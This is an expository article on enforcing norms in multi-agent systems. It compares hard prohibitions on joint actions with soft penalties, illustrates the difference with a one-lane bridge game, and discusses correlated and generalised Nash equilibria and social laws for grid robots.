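# Hard norms and soft penalties in multi-agent systems: how a set of permitted joint actions restricts joint policies

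## Joint policies, norms and penalties

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers that act in a shared environment, such as robots in one warehouse or programs that quote prices for the same insurer. These groups usually work under norms, which are rules about what the agents may or must not do. Many norms apply to combinations of actions. For example, either of two robots may enter a narrow aisle, but not both at once.

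A designer can enforce a norm either by removing the forbidden joint actions, so that they occur with probability zero, or by leaving them available and penalising them. Research on normative systems similarly distinguishes norms that designers build in from norms that sanctions enforce. A mild penalty clearly differs from removal, but a very heavy one may lead to the same behaviour, and determining when it does requires a precise model.

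### From one decision-maker to several

The usual model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, which has a set S of states and a set A of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected total reward. This total may cover a fixed number of steps or, if the process never ends, may give less weight to later rewards.

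Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this model can include other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. If they adapt, the transition rule that the first agent faces changes.

The stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in *Stochastic Games* (1953), removes this limit. At each step, all agents choose their actions at the same time, and these form a joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n). The set A now contains all joint actions and grows quickly with the number of agents, because n agents with k actions each have k^n joint actions. The current state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state. Many machine learning researchers, including Littman, call this a Markov game.

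Rewards also depend on the joint action. In *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, Yorulmaz and Basar (2025) give each player a separate reward function, so the players' interests can conflict. If all the reward functions are the same, the agents form a team. A central controller that saw the whole state and chose the joint action would then face an ordinary Markov decision process with a much larger set of actions. Real teams are harder to handle because their members choose separately and often see different things.

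A joint policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each joint action a in each state s or, more generally, the probability π(a | h) given the history h of everything up to the present step. Under independent policies, each agent draws its action separately, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) calls this a "product policy". Under a coordinated policy, the agents' random choices are correlated, for example because they all use one random seed drawn at the start, as in Yorulmaz and Basar's "correlated policy".

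### The feasibility set

The feasibility set F contains the pairs of state and joint action that the norms permit, and F(s) is the part of it that belongs to state s. Dong (2025), in *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments*, uses such a set in a model of reinsurance, the business of insuring insurers. There F follows from the organisation's own norms together with outside regulation, and every feasible joint policy has to satisfy

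Pr[(s_t, a_t) ∈ F for all t] = 1.

The probability in this hard-norm condition covers both the agents' random choices and the chance events of the environment. With finitely many states and actions, the condition requires a policy to give probability zero to every forbidden joint action after every history that can arise. It does not restrict what the policy would do after an impossible history.

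Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves properties of systems mathematically, sometimes use "hard" more strictly. *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (2016) treats satisfaction with probability one as a relaxation of a constraint that must hold on every possible run, and notes that the relaxed problem can be solved in polynomial time. The distinction matters for requirements about what keeps happening forever. For example, a coin could land heads on every toss forever, although this has probability zero. For norms that a single step can break, the distinction disappears in a finite model, because any possible violation happens after finitely many steps and therefore has positive probability.

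Since F contains joint actions, a separate list of permitted actions for each agent cannot in general replace it. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) uses the term "coupled" for constraints whose values depend on what the agents do jointly. In a similar setting, *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) defines the policies open to one agent only relative to the policies of all the others. Both papers deal with limits on expected cost, but under F, too, whether an agent's action is permissible can depend on what another agent is doing at that moment.

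A hard norm restricts independent policies more than coordinated ones. If the agents randomise independently in state s, every combination of actions to which they individually give positive probability will sometimes occur, so all those combinations must lie in the feasibility set F(s). With a shared signal, the agents can alternate between two permitted joint actions without ever producing a forbidden combination of the two.

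### A penalty as a price

The soft form leaves every action available and changes the reward:

r_λ(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ v(s, a).

Here v(s, a) is the number of violations when the agents take joint action a in state s, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight of each violation. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) defines a similar "soft-constrained" decision process, which subtracts a penalty from a nominal reward and leaves the states, actions and transitions unchanged. The paper's method learns the penalty from observed behaviour.

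Dong describes norms as hard constraints and reward as something that shapes trade-offs within the feasible region. The norms therefore determine which policies are candidates, and reward then ranks the candidates. A team may give up some profit for lower risk, or the reverse, as long as both options are permitted. It may not take a forbidden action, however much reward the action would bring.

Under a penalty it can, and the price is easy to state for a single agent or for a team with a common reward. Write V(π) for the expected total reward of a policy, N(π) for its expected number of violations, and V_F for the best expected reward among policies that obey the norm. Obedient policies pay no penalty, so the soft form leaves their value unchanged. A policy π that breaks the norm does better than all of them exactly when

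V(π) − V_F > λ N(π),

that is, when the extra reward per expected violation exceeds λ. Whether a penalty prevents violations thus depends on how tempting the violations are, which the designer may not know in advance. It also depends on units. Multiplying all rewards by ten while keeping λ fixed makes every violation ten times cheaper in relative terms. The same change has no effect on which policies satisfy a hard norm, or on how reward ranks them.

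There is something to say for penalties all the same. The hard-norm condition makes no distinction between a slight breach and a grave one. If the designer has drawn F badly and excluded something harmless, or something that an emergency calls for, no benefit can outweigh the mistake. A penalty leaves that possibility open. A hard norm can also cost reward even when F is right, because the best permitted policy of a team can never do better than its best policy overall. (For agents with conflicting interests this last point can fail. Taking options away from everyone sometimes leaves everyone better off.)

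### Weaker requirements than a hard norm

Several requirements lie between forbidding every violation and only penalizing violations. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn policies from experience. Four types matter most here. To write them in one notation, let the cost c(s, a) be 1 if the pair (s, a) lies outside F and 0 otherwise.

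| Requirement, roughly from strongest to weakest | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every step permitted, with probability one | Pr[(s_t, a_t) ∈ F for all t] = 1 |
| Total budget B, with probability one | Pr[Σ_t c(s_t, a_t) ≤ B] = 1 |
| No violation, with probability at least 1 − δ | Pr[(s_t, a_t) ∈ F for all t] ≥ 1 − δ |
| Budget d on expected cost | E[Σ_t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d |

A total budget that must hold with probability one allows some violations but limits their total in every run. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study this case for one controller in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, with a budget of Δ units of damage. In the strictest case, Δ = 0, the budget becomes a hard norm again.

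They also show that the best policy under such a budget may need memory. In their counterexample, an agent can go left, which brings both reward and damage, or go right, which ends the episode. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this, because the state is the same at every step. The only such policy that stays within the budget always goes right, and it earns the least.

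They solve this by making the remaining budget part of the state. For each state and action, they compute the smallest budget with which the agent can be sure of staying within its limit. The feasible policies are those that give probability zero to every action needing more than the remaining budget. A total budget that must hold with probability one therefore becomes a feasibility set over a larger set of states.

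If costs are never negative, limiting the final total is equivalent to limiting the running total after every step, because the running total cannot fall. But when some actions have negative costs, the running total can exceed the limit and later fall back within it. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore distinguishes the two kinds of limit.

The requirement with 1 − δ limits how often runs go wrong but not how badly, because after the first violation in a run, further violations make no difference to the formula. A limit on expected cost, the standard requirement in a constrained Markov decision process, is looser in another way. It averages over runs, so it allows a few very costly runs if they are rare enough or if the other runs have low enough costs.

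The order in the table is rough because it depends on the numbers chosen. A total budget of one violation per run allows a policy that commits exactly one violation in every run. A limit of δ on the probability that a run contains any violation rules this policy out for any δ below 1, but it may allow a rare run with a hundred violations, which the total budget would not.

Even the expected budget in the bottom row can be stricter than the chance requirement above it. Wachi and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits. The same argument works for forbidden pairs. If the expected number of violations is at most δ, the probability of any violation is also at most δ, so a policy that meets an undiscounted expected budget with d = δ also meets the chance requirement. The converse fails because a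 policy can meet the chance requirement and still commit many violations in the runs where violations occur. When B, δ and d are all zero, the four requirements coincide, because a cost that is never negative and averages zero must be zero with probability one.

Wachi and colleagues observe that requirements that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward than requirements on average values, and they leave the choice to the application. That seems right, although the comparison above suggests the thresholds deserve as much attention as the type of formula.

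From here on, "soft" refers only to penalties, meaning amounts subtracted from reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the word differently in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They call a constraint on expected cost hard if its threshold equals the lowest cost that any run can have, and soft if the threshold is higher. If that minimum is zero, every positive expected budget is soft in their sense. Here, a limit on total cost is called a budget, whether it applies to the expected total or to the total of each run. Budgets and penalties need separate terms because a budget restricts the choice of policies even when exceeding it would increase reward, while a penalty with a fixed weight does not.

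### Dead ends

Under hard norms, a state may have no permitted joint action, because the definition of F does not guarantee one. Penalties avoid this problem. Much of the theory on hard norms assumes that it does not arise. *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games*, for example, considers only "non-blocking" games, in which at least one action is available in every state. Dong similarly assumes that every forbidden pair has a closest permitted joint action to replace it, and uses this to show that any joint policy has a norm-compliant counterpart.

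A dead end is a state s for which F(s) is empty, or a state from which the agents cannot surely avoid reaching such a state. The second case matters because the agents may lose the ability to surely avoid an empty F(s) many steps before they reach one. In a finite model, a backward search finds all dead ends. It starts with a list of the states in which F(s) is empty, then adds every state in which each permitted joint action has a positive probability of leading to a state already on the list, and repeats this step until the list stops growing.

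If agents know the state and it is not on the final list, they can always pick a permitted joint action that keeps them off the list. No joint policy satisfies the hard-norm condition from a state on the list, whatever reward it earns. Castellano and colleagues compute their smallest sufficient budget with a recursion of the same form, taking the worst case over chance and the best case over the agent's later choices. Shields, which block an action before it makes a later violation unavoidable, depend on this kind of look-ahead.

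Checking each joint action against F at the moment of choice is not enough, because a permitted action can lead to a state where every continuation is forbidden. Under a penalty, agents in that state could still act and incur the penalty, but under a hard norm they have no permitted action. The designer therefore has to keep them out of such states beforehand or add a rule for what happens there.

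## Two vehicles at a one-lane bridge

Two vehicles reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge at the same moment. Each vehicle either goes or waits. Crossing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. The norm forbids only the joint action in which both go. The example has one state and one step, and it has no dead ends because both vehicles can always wait. Any difference between a hard norm and a penalty therefore comes from how the norm links the two vehicles' actions.

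### Three permitted joint actions

With the action of vehicle 1 written first, the feasibility set is

F = {(go, wait), (wait, go), (wait, wait)}.

Separate lists of permitted actions, one for each vehicle, cannot reproduce F. The combinations of two lists form a product set. Each vehicle has two actions, so a product set has one, two or four members, but F has three.

The designer can still choose lists whose combinations all lie inside F. If both lists contained "go", the combinations would include both vehicles going, so at least one list must contain only "wait". F therefore has two largest product subsets. In one, vehicle 1 may go or wait and vehicle 2 may only wait; in the other, the roles are reversed. Each requires one particular vehicle always to wait, which rules out a crossing that the norm permits. Laws addressed to individual agents, such as traffic laws for robots, must restrict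 the agents to such a product subset in every state.

### A penalty for a team

Suppose now that the vehicles form a team with a common reward, and that the designer replaces the prohibition with a penalty w, which the team pays when both go. Vehicle 1 goes with probability p and vehicle 2, independently, with probability q. Each vehicle that goes adds 1 to the reward, even in a collision, and w covers the damage. The team's expected value is

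p + q − wpq = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) − (w − 1)pq.

On the right-hand side, (1 − p)(1 − q) is the probability that both vehicles wait, and pq is the probability that both go. If w is above 1, neither deduction is negative, so the value cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the vehicles never both wait and never both go. With independent draws, this requires one vehicle to always go and the other to always wait.

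Every penalty w above 1 therefore leads to a permitted optimum, and w = 1.01 works as well as w = 1,000. If w is below 1, the team does best when both vehicles always go, which is worth 2 − w. If w is exactly 1, the team loses nothing by sending the second vehicle as well as the first. This threshold agrees with the general test for penalties, because the best permitted policy is worth 1 and the extra reward per expected collision, (p + q − 1)/pq, is never more than 1.

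This is the favourable case for penalties, since a finite w gives the same behaviour as the hard norm, provided somebody chooses between the two optima. If each vehicle computes an optimum by itself, vehicle 1 may settle on the one in which vehicle 1 goes and vehicle 2 on the one in which vehicle 2 goes, and they collide.

### Identical vehicles

The designer may have to give both vehicles the same policy, for example because they run the same software and observe nothing that distinguishes them. Then q = p, and the value becomes 2p − wp². For any w of at least 1, the value is greatest at p = 1/w, where it equals 1/w and the vehicles collide with probability 1/w².

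| Penalty w | Probability that each vehicle goes | Collision probability | Team's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.01 |

No finite penalty brings the collision probability to zero. If both vehicles start from always waiting and raise p slightly, the team gains 2p from crossings and loses wp² in expected penalties. The gain exceeds the loss whenever p is positive and below 2/w, and such a p exists for every finite w.

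A hard norm requires p² = 0, so both vehicles must always wait. There are no collisions, but the team earns nothing. With a soft penalty of w = 10, a vehicle sometimes crosses, and one encounter in a hundred ends in a collision. The soft penalty is the better choice if a collision is about as bad as ten crossings are good, and the hard norm is better if no number of crossings could make up for a collision.

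Ba and Pang (2018), in *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, prove that a large enough finite penalty exactly reproduces the constrained optimum of a single optimisation problem if two conditions hold. The objective must not change faster than some fixed rate, and the quantity that the penalty multiplies must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the permitted set. For identical vehicles, the distance is p, the probability that each one goes, but the penalty for collisions averages wp², and p² is almost flat near zero. A penalty of wp would work, since any w above 2 would push p to zero, but it would penalise a vehicle for going whether or not the other vehicle went too. In one of their own examples, Ba and Pang find the same weakness in a squared penalty, whose solutions lie slightly outside the permitted set for every finite weight.

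Vehicles running identical software can behave differently if they can observe their direction of travel, because one program can contain the rule that northbound traffic goes first. The designer has then chosen one of the product subsets again, and southbound vehicles wait whenever they meet a northbound one.

### A shared signal

The vehicles do better with a traffic light. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which end of the bridge gets green while the other gets red, and both vehicles follow the rule "go on green, wait on red". Then (go, wait) and (wait, go) each have probability one half. The team's value is 1, each vehicle gets half the crossings, and the vehicles never collide. The light has to show a different colour at each end, because identical vehicles that saw the same colour would be no better able to take turns than before.

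Suppose that each vehicle must cross with probability at least one half in every encounter. No permitted pair of independent policies meets this requirement, because if the crossing probabilities p and q are both at least 1/2, the collision probability pq is at least 1/4. Any guaranteed share above zero also rules out independent policies, since pq is then positive. Exactly one coordinated policy qualifies. The probabilities of (go, wait) and (wait, go) must each be at least one half and cannot add up to more than 1, so both are one half, as with the light.

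A penalty does not prevent collisions here. If the vehicles act independently and have the same guaranteed shares, the team's best choice for any penalty w above 2 is p = q = 1/2, the lowest values the guarantee allows. The vehicles then collide in a quarter of encounters. Raising w further lowers the team's value, 1 − w/4, without reducing collisions.

If the same two vehicles meet repeatedly, they can take turns by counting their encounters. Each then gets half the crossings over time, although not an even chance in each encounter. The count coordinates them in place of the light, but this fails if they ever disagree about the count.

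The permitted independent policies are the pairs (p, q) with pq = 0, which form two edges of the unit square. This set is not convex, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint, (1/2, 1/2). The permitted coordinated policies do form a convex set, because a mixture of two policies that never produce a collision never produces one either. Lack of convexity can cause a duality gap when a designer replaces a limit on violations with a penalty for them.

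### Vehicles with separate interests

Now suppose each vehicle maximises only its own expected payoff. A vehicle gains 1 by going and loses w if both go. If vehicle 1 goes with probability p and vehicle 2 independently goes with probability q, vehicle 1's expected payoff is p(1 − wq). A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. When w is above 1, there are two equilibria without randomisation, and in each of them one vehicle goes and the other waits.

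There is also a mixed equilibrium. Vehicle 1 will randomise only if going and waiting have the same expected payoff, so 1 − wq = 0, or q = 1/w. The same argument for vehicle 2 gives p = 1/w. The collision probability is again 1/w², and each vehicle's expected payoff is zero, the same as if it never crossed.

The probabilities match those of the identical team, although the team loses w once per collision and here each vehicle loses w. If the two vehicles instead split a total penalty of w, each loses w/2 and the equilibrium probability rises to 2/w. With w = 10, they then collide in 4% of encounters, compared with 1% for the team, because each vehicle ignores the other's half of the penalty.

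Roth (2017) analyzes the same game in *NETS 412*, a set of lecture notes on algorithmic game theory, with a payoff of −100 for each driver in a crash, which corresponds to w = 101. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/101, so both stop about 98% of the time and both go about 0.01% of the time. Roth also notes that a traffic light produces the fair outcome, in which each driver goes half the time and nobody crashes, while no independent strategies can.

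With the light, the drivers are in a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by the game theorist Robert Aumann. This is a probability distribution over joint actions in which an agent told only its own action has no reason to deviate if the others follow theirs. At the bridge, a driver facing red knows that the other will go, and so would get a negative payoff, 1 − w, by going too. A driver facing green knows that the other will wait, and so has no reason to wait. Each driver's expected payoff is 1/2, compared with zero in the mixed equilibrium.

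A signal can prevent the bad combination without telling each agent what the other will do. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) shows this with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to be peaceful or aggressive. Two peaceful players get 8 each, and two aggressive players get nothing. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 10 and the other gets 3. A device draws one of three outcomes with equal probability. The first player learns only whether the first outcome was drawn, and the second player learns only whether the third was. Each player is aggressive if their outcome was drawn and peaceful otherwise, so they are never both aggressive.

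The players are therefore never aggressive together, and each averages 7, compared with 6 in the mixed equilibrium. A player told to be peaceful does not know which of two outcomes occurred, and expects 5.5 from obeying and 5 from turning aggressive.

### What a shared prohibition settles

Suppose the norm again forbids both vehicles from going, instead of penalizing it. The choices open to vehicle 1 then depend on vehicle 2. Vehicle 1 may choose any p if q = 0, but only p = 0 if q > 0. In an ordinary game, each player's options are fixed in advance, so they cannot depend on another player's choice.

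Debreu's *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952) describes social systems in which the actions of all the other agents determine the set from which an agent may choose. In equilibrium, every agent's action lies in its own restricted set, and no agent prefers another action in that set. Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) also lets each player's constraints depend on the strategies of all the players. Such an equilibrium is now usually called a generalised Nash equilibrium. For stochastic games, *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* credits Altman and Shwartz (2000) with introducing constrained equilibria. It also studies games with cost limits that must hold at every moment, and reduces them to games with restricted action sets.

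In the notation of the bridge, a generalised Nash equilibrium is a pair (p, q) that satisfies two conditions. The pair itself is permitted, and neither vehicle can gain by moving to another probability that is permitted given what the other vehicle does. All permitted pairs have pq = 0, so there are few cases to check:

- At (1, 0), vehicle 1 already has the most it can get, and vehicle 2 may only wait. The pair qualifies, and so does (0, 1).
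- At (0, 0), either vehicle may go, because the other is waiting, and would gain by it. The pair does not qualify.
- At (p, 0) with p strictly between 0 and 1, vehicle 1 may raise p to 1 and would gain. The pair does not qualify, and neither does its mirror image.

The prohibition rules out the mixed equilibrium, with probability 1/w for each vehicle, which is the only equilibrium that involves collisions. It also rules out the outcome in which both vehicles wait forever. The two remaining outcomes differ only in which vehicle yields, and the prohibition does not determine which of them occurs.

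Such games often have several equilibria. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) gives an example in which two players each choose a number, and the two numbers may add up to at most 1. The first player wants 1 and the second wants 1/2. Every division that gives the first player α between 1/2 and 1, and the second player 1 − α, is an equilibrium.

They also report that the economist Tatsuro Ichiishi denied that such a model is a game. A player must know the others' strategies to know its own permitted set, but the others must know that player's strategy to know their permitted sets. This is a practical difficulty at the bridge, where two vehicles that decide at the same moment will both go if each assumes the other will wait.

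Facchinei and Kanzow reply that a designer can still use the concept by computing an equilibrium and putting it into effect. In one of their applications, engineers treat the wires in a telephone cable as players, and a single decision-maker sets the power on each wire to an equilibrium value. At the bridge, the designer would decide before either vehicle arrives which one yields. Decentralised shields, which block actions in each agent separately, also require this choice to be made in advance.

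### Existence, tolerances and prices

It is easy to see that an equilibrium exists at the bridge, but general theorems do not cover the case well. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, set out what the classical results assume. Debreu's theorem requires every player to have some permitted response whatever the others do, and here a vehicle can always wait. Rosen's requires the set of permitted joint strategies to be convex, which it is not here. They point out that even simple constraints containing a product of two players' variables, such as pq, destroy convexity.

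The usual proofs that an equilibrium exists look for a fixed point of the players' best responses, and they need the permitted responses to vary continuously. These proofs don't apply at the bridge, because vehicle 1 may choose any p when q = 0 but only p = 0 as soon as q rises above zero.

The jump disappears if the norm allows collisions with probability up to a small positive δ. Their own theorem replaces Rosen's convexity with two weaker conditions. Each player's payoff and constraints must be concave in that player's own strategy, and wherever a limit binds, each player must be able to ease it by changing its own strategy. The bridge satisfies both conditions with a positive tolerance. With zero tolerance it fails the second, because once vehicle 2 is certain to wait, nothing vehicle 1 does can change pq. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) uses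 a similar requirement for stochastic games, the Slater condition, under which each player can always meet its own constraints with some slack. A limit of zero collisions allows no slack because the collision probability can't be negative.

Even a very small tolerance can also change the equilibria. If going carries no penalty of its own, each vehicle raises its probability of going until the limit binds, so the equilibria are the pairs with pq = δ. With δ = 0.01, they run from (1, 0.01) to (0.01, 1) and include (0.1, 0.1), the policy that identical team members choose at w = 10. That policy yields 0.2 crossings per encounter, against 1.01 at either end of the range. As δ shrinks, the symmetric equilibrium approaches (0, 0), which is not an equilibrium under the hard norm.

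Jordan and Kamgarpour give a method by which separate learners can reach an approximate equilibrium in potential games, where a single function gives every player's gain from changing strategy. The bridge game is a potential game when it allows a collision probability pq of up to δ. Each player adds to its payoff a term proportional to log(δ − pq), which falls toward minus infinity as pq approaches δ. If the learning steps are small enough, the players never exceed δ while they learn. The added term is a penalty, but it enforces a hard limit on the collision probability because it takes effect before a violation.

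In a test on a two-player cooperative game in which the product of the players' contributions could not exceed 0.15, the method kept every step within the limit. But the players must start strictly inside the limit, which is impossible when δ = 0. Also, if both vehicles start at the same probability and apply the same update, their probabilities stay equal, and they can approach only the least productive equilibrium.

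Ba and Pang prove that an equilibrium of a game that penalises violations also solves the game that prohibits them if and only if that equilibrium is permitted. At the bridge, the two equilibria without randomisation are permitted, but the mixed one is not, whatever the penalty w. Ba and Pang say the difficulty arises because the penalty needed to deter one player can depend on what the others do. To deter vehicle 1 from going, w must exceed 1/q, where q is the probability that vehicle 2 goes, so the penalty must be very large if vehicle 2 rarely goes.

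Randomisation is not the only way for a forbidden equilibrium to survive. In another of Ba and Pang's examples, two players choose numbers between 0 and 4, each wants its own number to be as large as possible, and three shared limits apply:

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2, and −x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2.

The penalty is a weight times the sum of the excesses. At (2, 2), the players exceed the first limit by 2 and meet the other two exactly. If the first player lowers its number a little, the excess over the first limit shrinks, but the excess over the third grows by the same amount. The total penalty does not change, and the player loses reward. The same is true for the second player, so (2, 2) remains an equilibrium for every weight above 1. Ba and Pang fix this by replacing the sum with the square root of the sum of the squared excesses. This penalty falls when one large excess shrinks and a small one appears,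 and for weights above 1 only the permitted equilibria remain.

Boufous and colleagues combine a shared signal with a shared prohibition, and prove that an equilibrium exists whenever the permitted distributions over joint actions form a closed, convex set, as they do at the bridge. Some of these equilibria would not hold without the prohibition. Suppose collisions carry no penalty. Without the prohibition, both vehicles would ignore the light and go. With it, a vehicle facing red would still gain by going, but is not allowed to because the other vehicle has green. The even-handed light is therefore an equilibrium, as is a light that favours vehicle 1 nine times in ten. A light that sometimes shows red at both ends is also an equilibrium, because a vehicle facing red cannot tell whether the other has green.

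## Traffic laws for mobile robots

At the bridge, a designer who knew both vehicles could decide in advance which one yields. This is harder when many robots share a building, different people program them, and nobody knows their errands beforehand. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, describe a Stanford project that planned to put about a hundred mobile robots in one building, with department members programming each robot individually. A single programmer would have to revise the program whenever a robot joined or left, and robots that negotiated every encounter might do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead propose fixed prohibitions, such as a rule to keep to the right, which every programmer obeys and can assume the others obey.

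### Useful laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz define a social law as a set of pairs (a, φ), each forbidding action a in any state where condition φ holds, with at most one pair for each action. All agents have the same possible states and actions, and the same law binds them all. A law removes some of each agent's actions but makes the results of the remaining ones more predictable, because the other agents have fewer ways to interfere. For example, a left turn at a junction could end in a collision if the other cars may do anything, but suitable traffic rules prevent this.

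The designer also chooses a set of focal states, the states an agent may have to travel between. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law. A law that forbade all movement would prevent every collision but would not be useful, because no robot could reach its destination.

This definition protects only an agent that follows a suitable plan. If each vehicle at the bridge only had to avoid a collision, it could always wait, so even an empty law would count as useful, although both vehicles could still choose to go. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) separates liveness goals, which each agent must be able to reach, from safety goals, which must hold for every combination of lawful strategies. Keeping every joint action inside the feasibility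 set F is a safety goal.

### Laws for a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots move on an n × n grid. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays still, and two robots collide if they are at the same point. The simplest law sends every robot along one closed route that passes through every point once. All the robots advance one point per step, so the distances between them along the route never change and they cannot collide. But the law leaves the robots' programmers no choices, and a robot on a 100 × 100 grid may need 9,999 steps to reach a neighbouring point.

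A second law also keeps the robots circulating, but lets them choose their routes. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give a version with a short proof. The robots start at different points on the border, cannot see each other, and must move at every step as follows:

- In the bottom row, move right. At the right-hand end, move up.
- In the top row, move left.
- In the leftmost column, move down until the bottom row.
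- In the second column from the left, between the top and bottom rows, move up.
- Everywhere else, move up or left.

Each robot crosses from the lower right corner to the upper left, then returns down the left side and along the bottom. Each step of the crossing goes one point up or one point left, so every route across takes 2(n − 1) steps. The return takes another 2(n − 1). Each point on the grid therefore has a fixed position in a cycle of 4(n − 1) steps, and every lawful move takes a robot to the next position in the cycle.

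Two robots can be at the same point only if they have the same position in the cycle. The robots start at border points, which all have different positions in the cycle, and their positions stay different because they all advance together. The rule for the second column stops robots from entering the leftmost column halfway up, which would let them skip part of the cycle.

On a 100 × 100 grid, this law can handle 396 robots, and a circuit takes 396 steps. From the lower right corner, a robot can reach any point within one circuit. If it has already passed its new goal when it receives it, it must wait for the next circuit.

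Shoham and Tennenholtz's main law lets robots move at closer to the speed of a robot alone, but it requires more space and some sensing. The number of robots, m, can be at most on the order of √n, and each robot must be able to see whether the points around it are occupied. The law lays a coarse grid of roads over the fine grid, enclosing blocks of 2m × 2m points.

The roads are one-way, and neighbouring roads run in opposite directions. At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first, and in a tie the robot travelling along a column has priority. A robot may turn at most k times, where k is a small constant, before it enters the block that contains its goal. It may stop only behind a stationary robot or where the law requires it to.

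Inside the block, the robot moves along the lowest row. When it sees another robot directly ahead or reaches the end of the row, it must wait 2n + ckm time units, where c is the time a robot needs for its first move after a stop. It then crosses to the far corner in exactly 4m − 2 steps, choosing its own route within marked limits, and leaves by a prescribed path.

One-way roads prevent head-on collisions, and the rules for junctions and stopping deal with crossing and following traffic. Inside a block, the fixed number of steps has the same effect as the cycle in the previous law. If two robots are heading for the far corner, the one that entered first is always closer to it, so they cannot be at the same point. Shoham and Tennenholtz make these points as remarks and do not give a full proof, which depends on the details of the rules.

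If a robot alone would need t steps, the law guarantees a plan that takes

t + 2n + o(n)

time units, where o(n) is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with n as the grid grows. A trip of n steps therefore takes about three times as long as it would alone. The extra 2n comes from the wait inside the block and does not shrink for short trips, so the bound for a trip of n/10 steps is about 21 times the time alone.

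Waiting for the others to finish saves energy because a robot's first move after a stop uses c units of energy instead of one, and waiting avoids repeated restarts. On long trips, a robot that waits uses hardly more energy than it would alone. Without the wait, a trip that would take t time units alone takes only about ct, which is 50% longer if c = 1.5. If the m robots took turns to move, a trip could take about m times as long as it would alone.

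### The harmless actions that a law forbids

Under these laws, the robots do not have to negotiate or follow a shared signal. Each robot checks its own state, including whatever it can see, and may choose any action the law permits in that state. Every resulting combination is safe, so the permitted joint actions form a product subset of F(s), as they did when one particular vehicle always waited at the bridge. The robots still need coordination, but in the circulating law a common clock and different starting points provide it before any robot moves.

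The drawback is that the prohibitions apply even when no other robot is in the way. A robot alone in the middle of the 100 × 100 grid is not allowed to move right, so it must travel 395 steps to reach the point immediately to its right.

*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) gives an example in which three factories each discharge waste into a river on one day of a three-day cycle. The fish die only if all three factories choose the same day, which happens in three of the 27 joint actions. To prevent these three, a law on individual actions must ban at least one factory's action in each.

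The smallest such law bans one day for each factory, with a different day for each. Each factory keeps two days, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint actions. The law thus forbids 16 harmless joint actions to prevent three harmful ones, and no other law that protects the fish leaves more than eight joint actions.

Shi and Naumov also consider a weaker kind of law, which they call gap-free. In the example, it bans only the first factory from discharging on day one. This leaves 18 joint actions, two of which kill the fish. If the fish die although everyone obeyed the law, the other two factories are both responsible, because either could have prevented it alone by choosing day one. This law permits twice as many harmless joint actions as the stronger law, but it does not guarantee that the fish survive.

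Better sensing can also allow a less restrictive law. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz study robots on a ring of stations, where a law that every robot must always move clockwise prevents collisions without any sensing. If the robots can see two stations in each direction, a looser law is enough. A robot must move clockwise if the station directly behind it is occupied. Otherwise it may stay still, and it may also move backwards if the two stations behind it are free.

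They prove that this looser law is minimal, meaning that a law forbidding only part of what it forbids would not be useful. A system can have several minimal laws; the bridge has two. The circulating law for the grid is also minimal, despite the detour of 395 steps. Robots that cannot see each other cannot tell which moves to the right would be harmless, so the law cannot allow only the harmless ones.

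### Finding a law

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of choosing truth values that satisfy every clause in a list. A clause such as "x or y or not z" is satisfied if at least one of its parts is true. In the matching design problem, an agent must get past the clauses one by one, using actions that stand for their parts. The action for x works only if the law forbids the action for "not x". A useful law therefore gives a solution to the original problem.

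The problem remains NP-complete even if the number of transitions that could change any one state is at most of order log |S|, where |S| is the number of states an agent can be in. With this limit, three further conditions together make the problem solvable in polynomial time:

- The number of focal states has a fixed limit.
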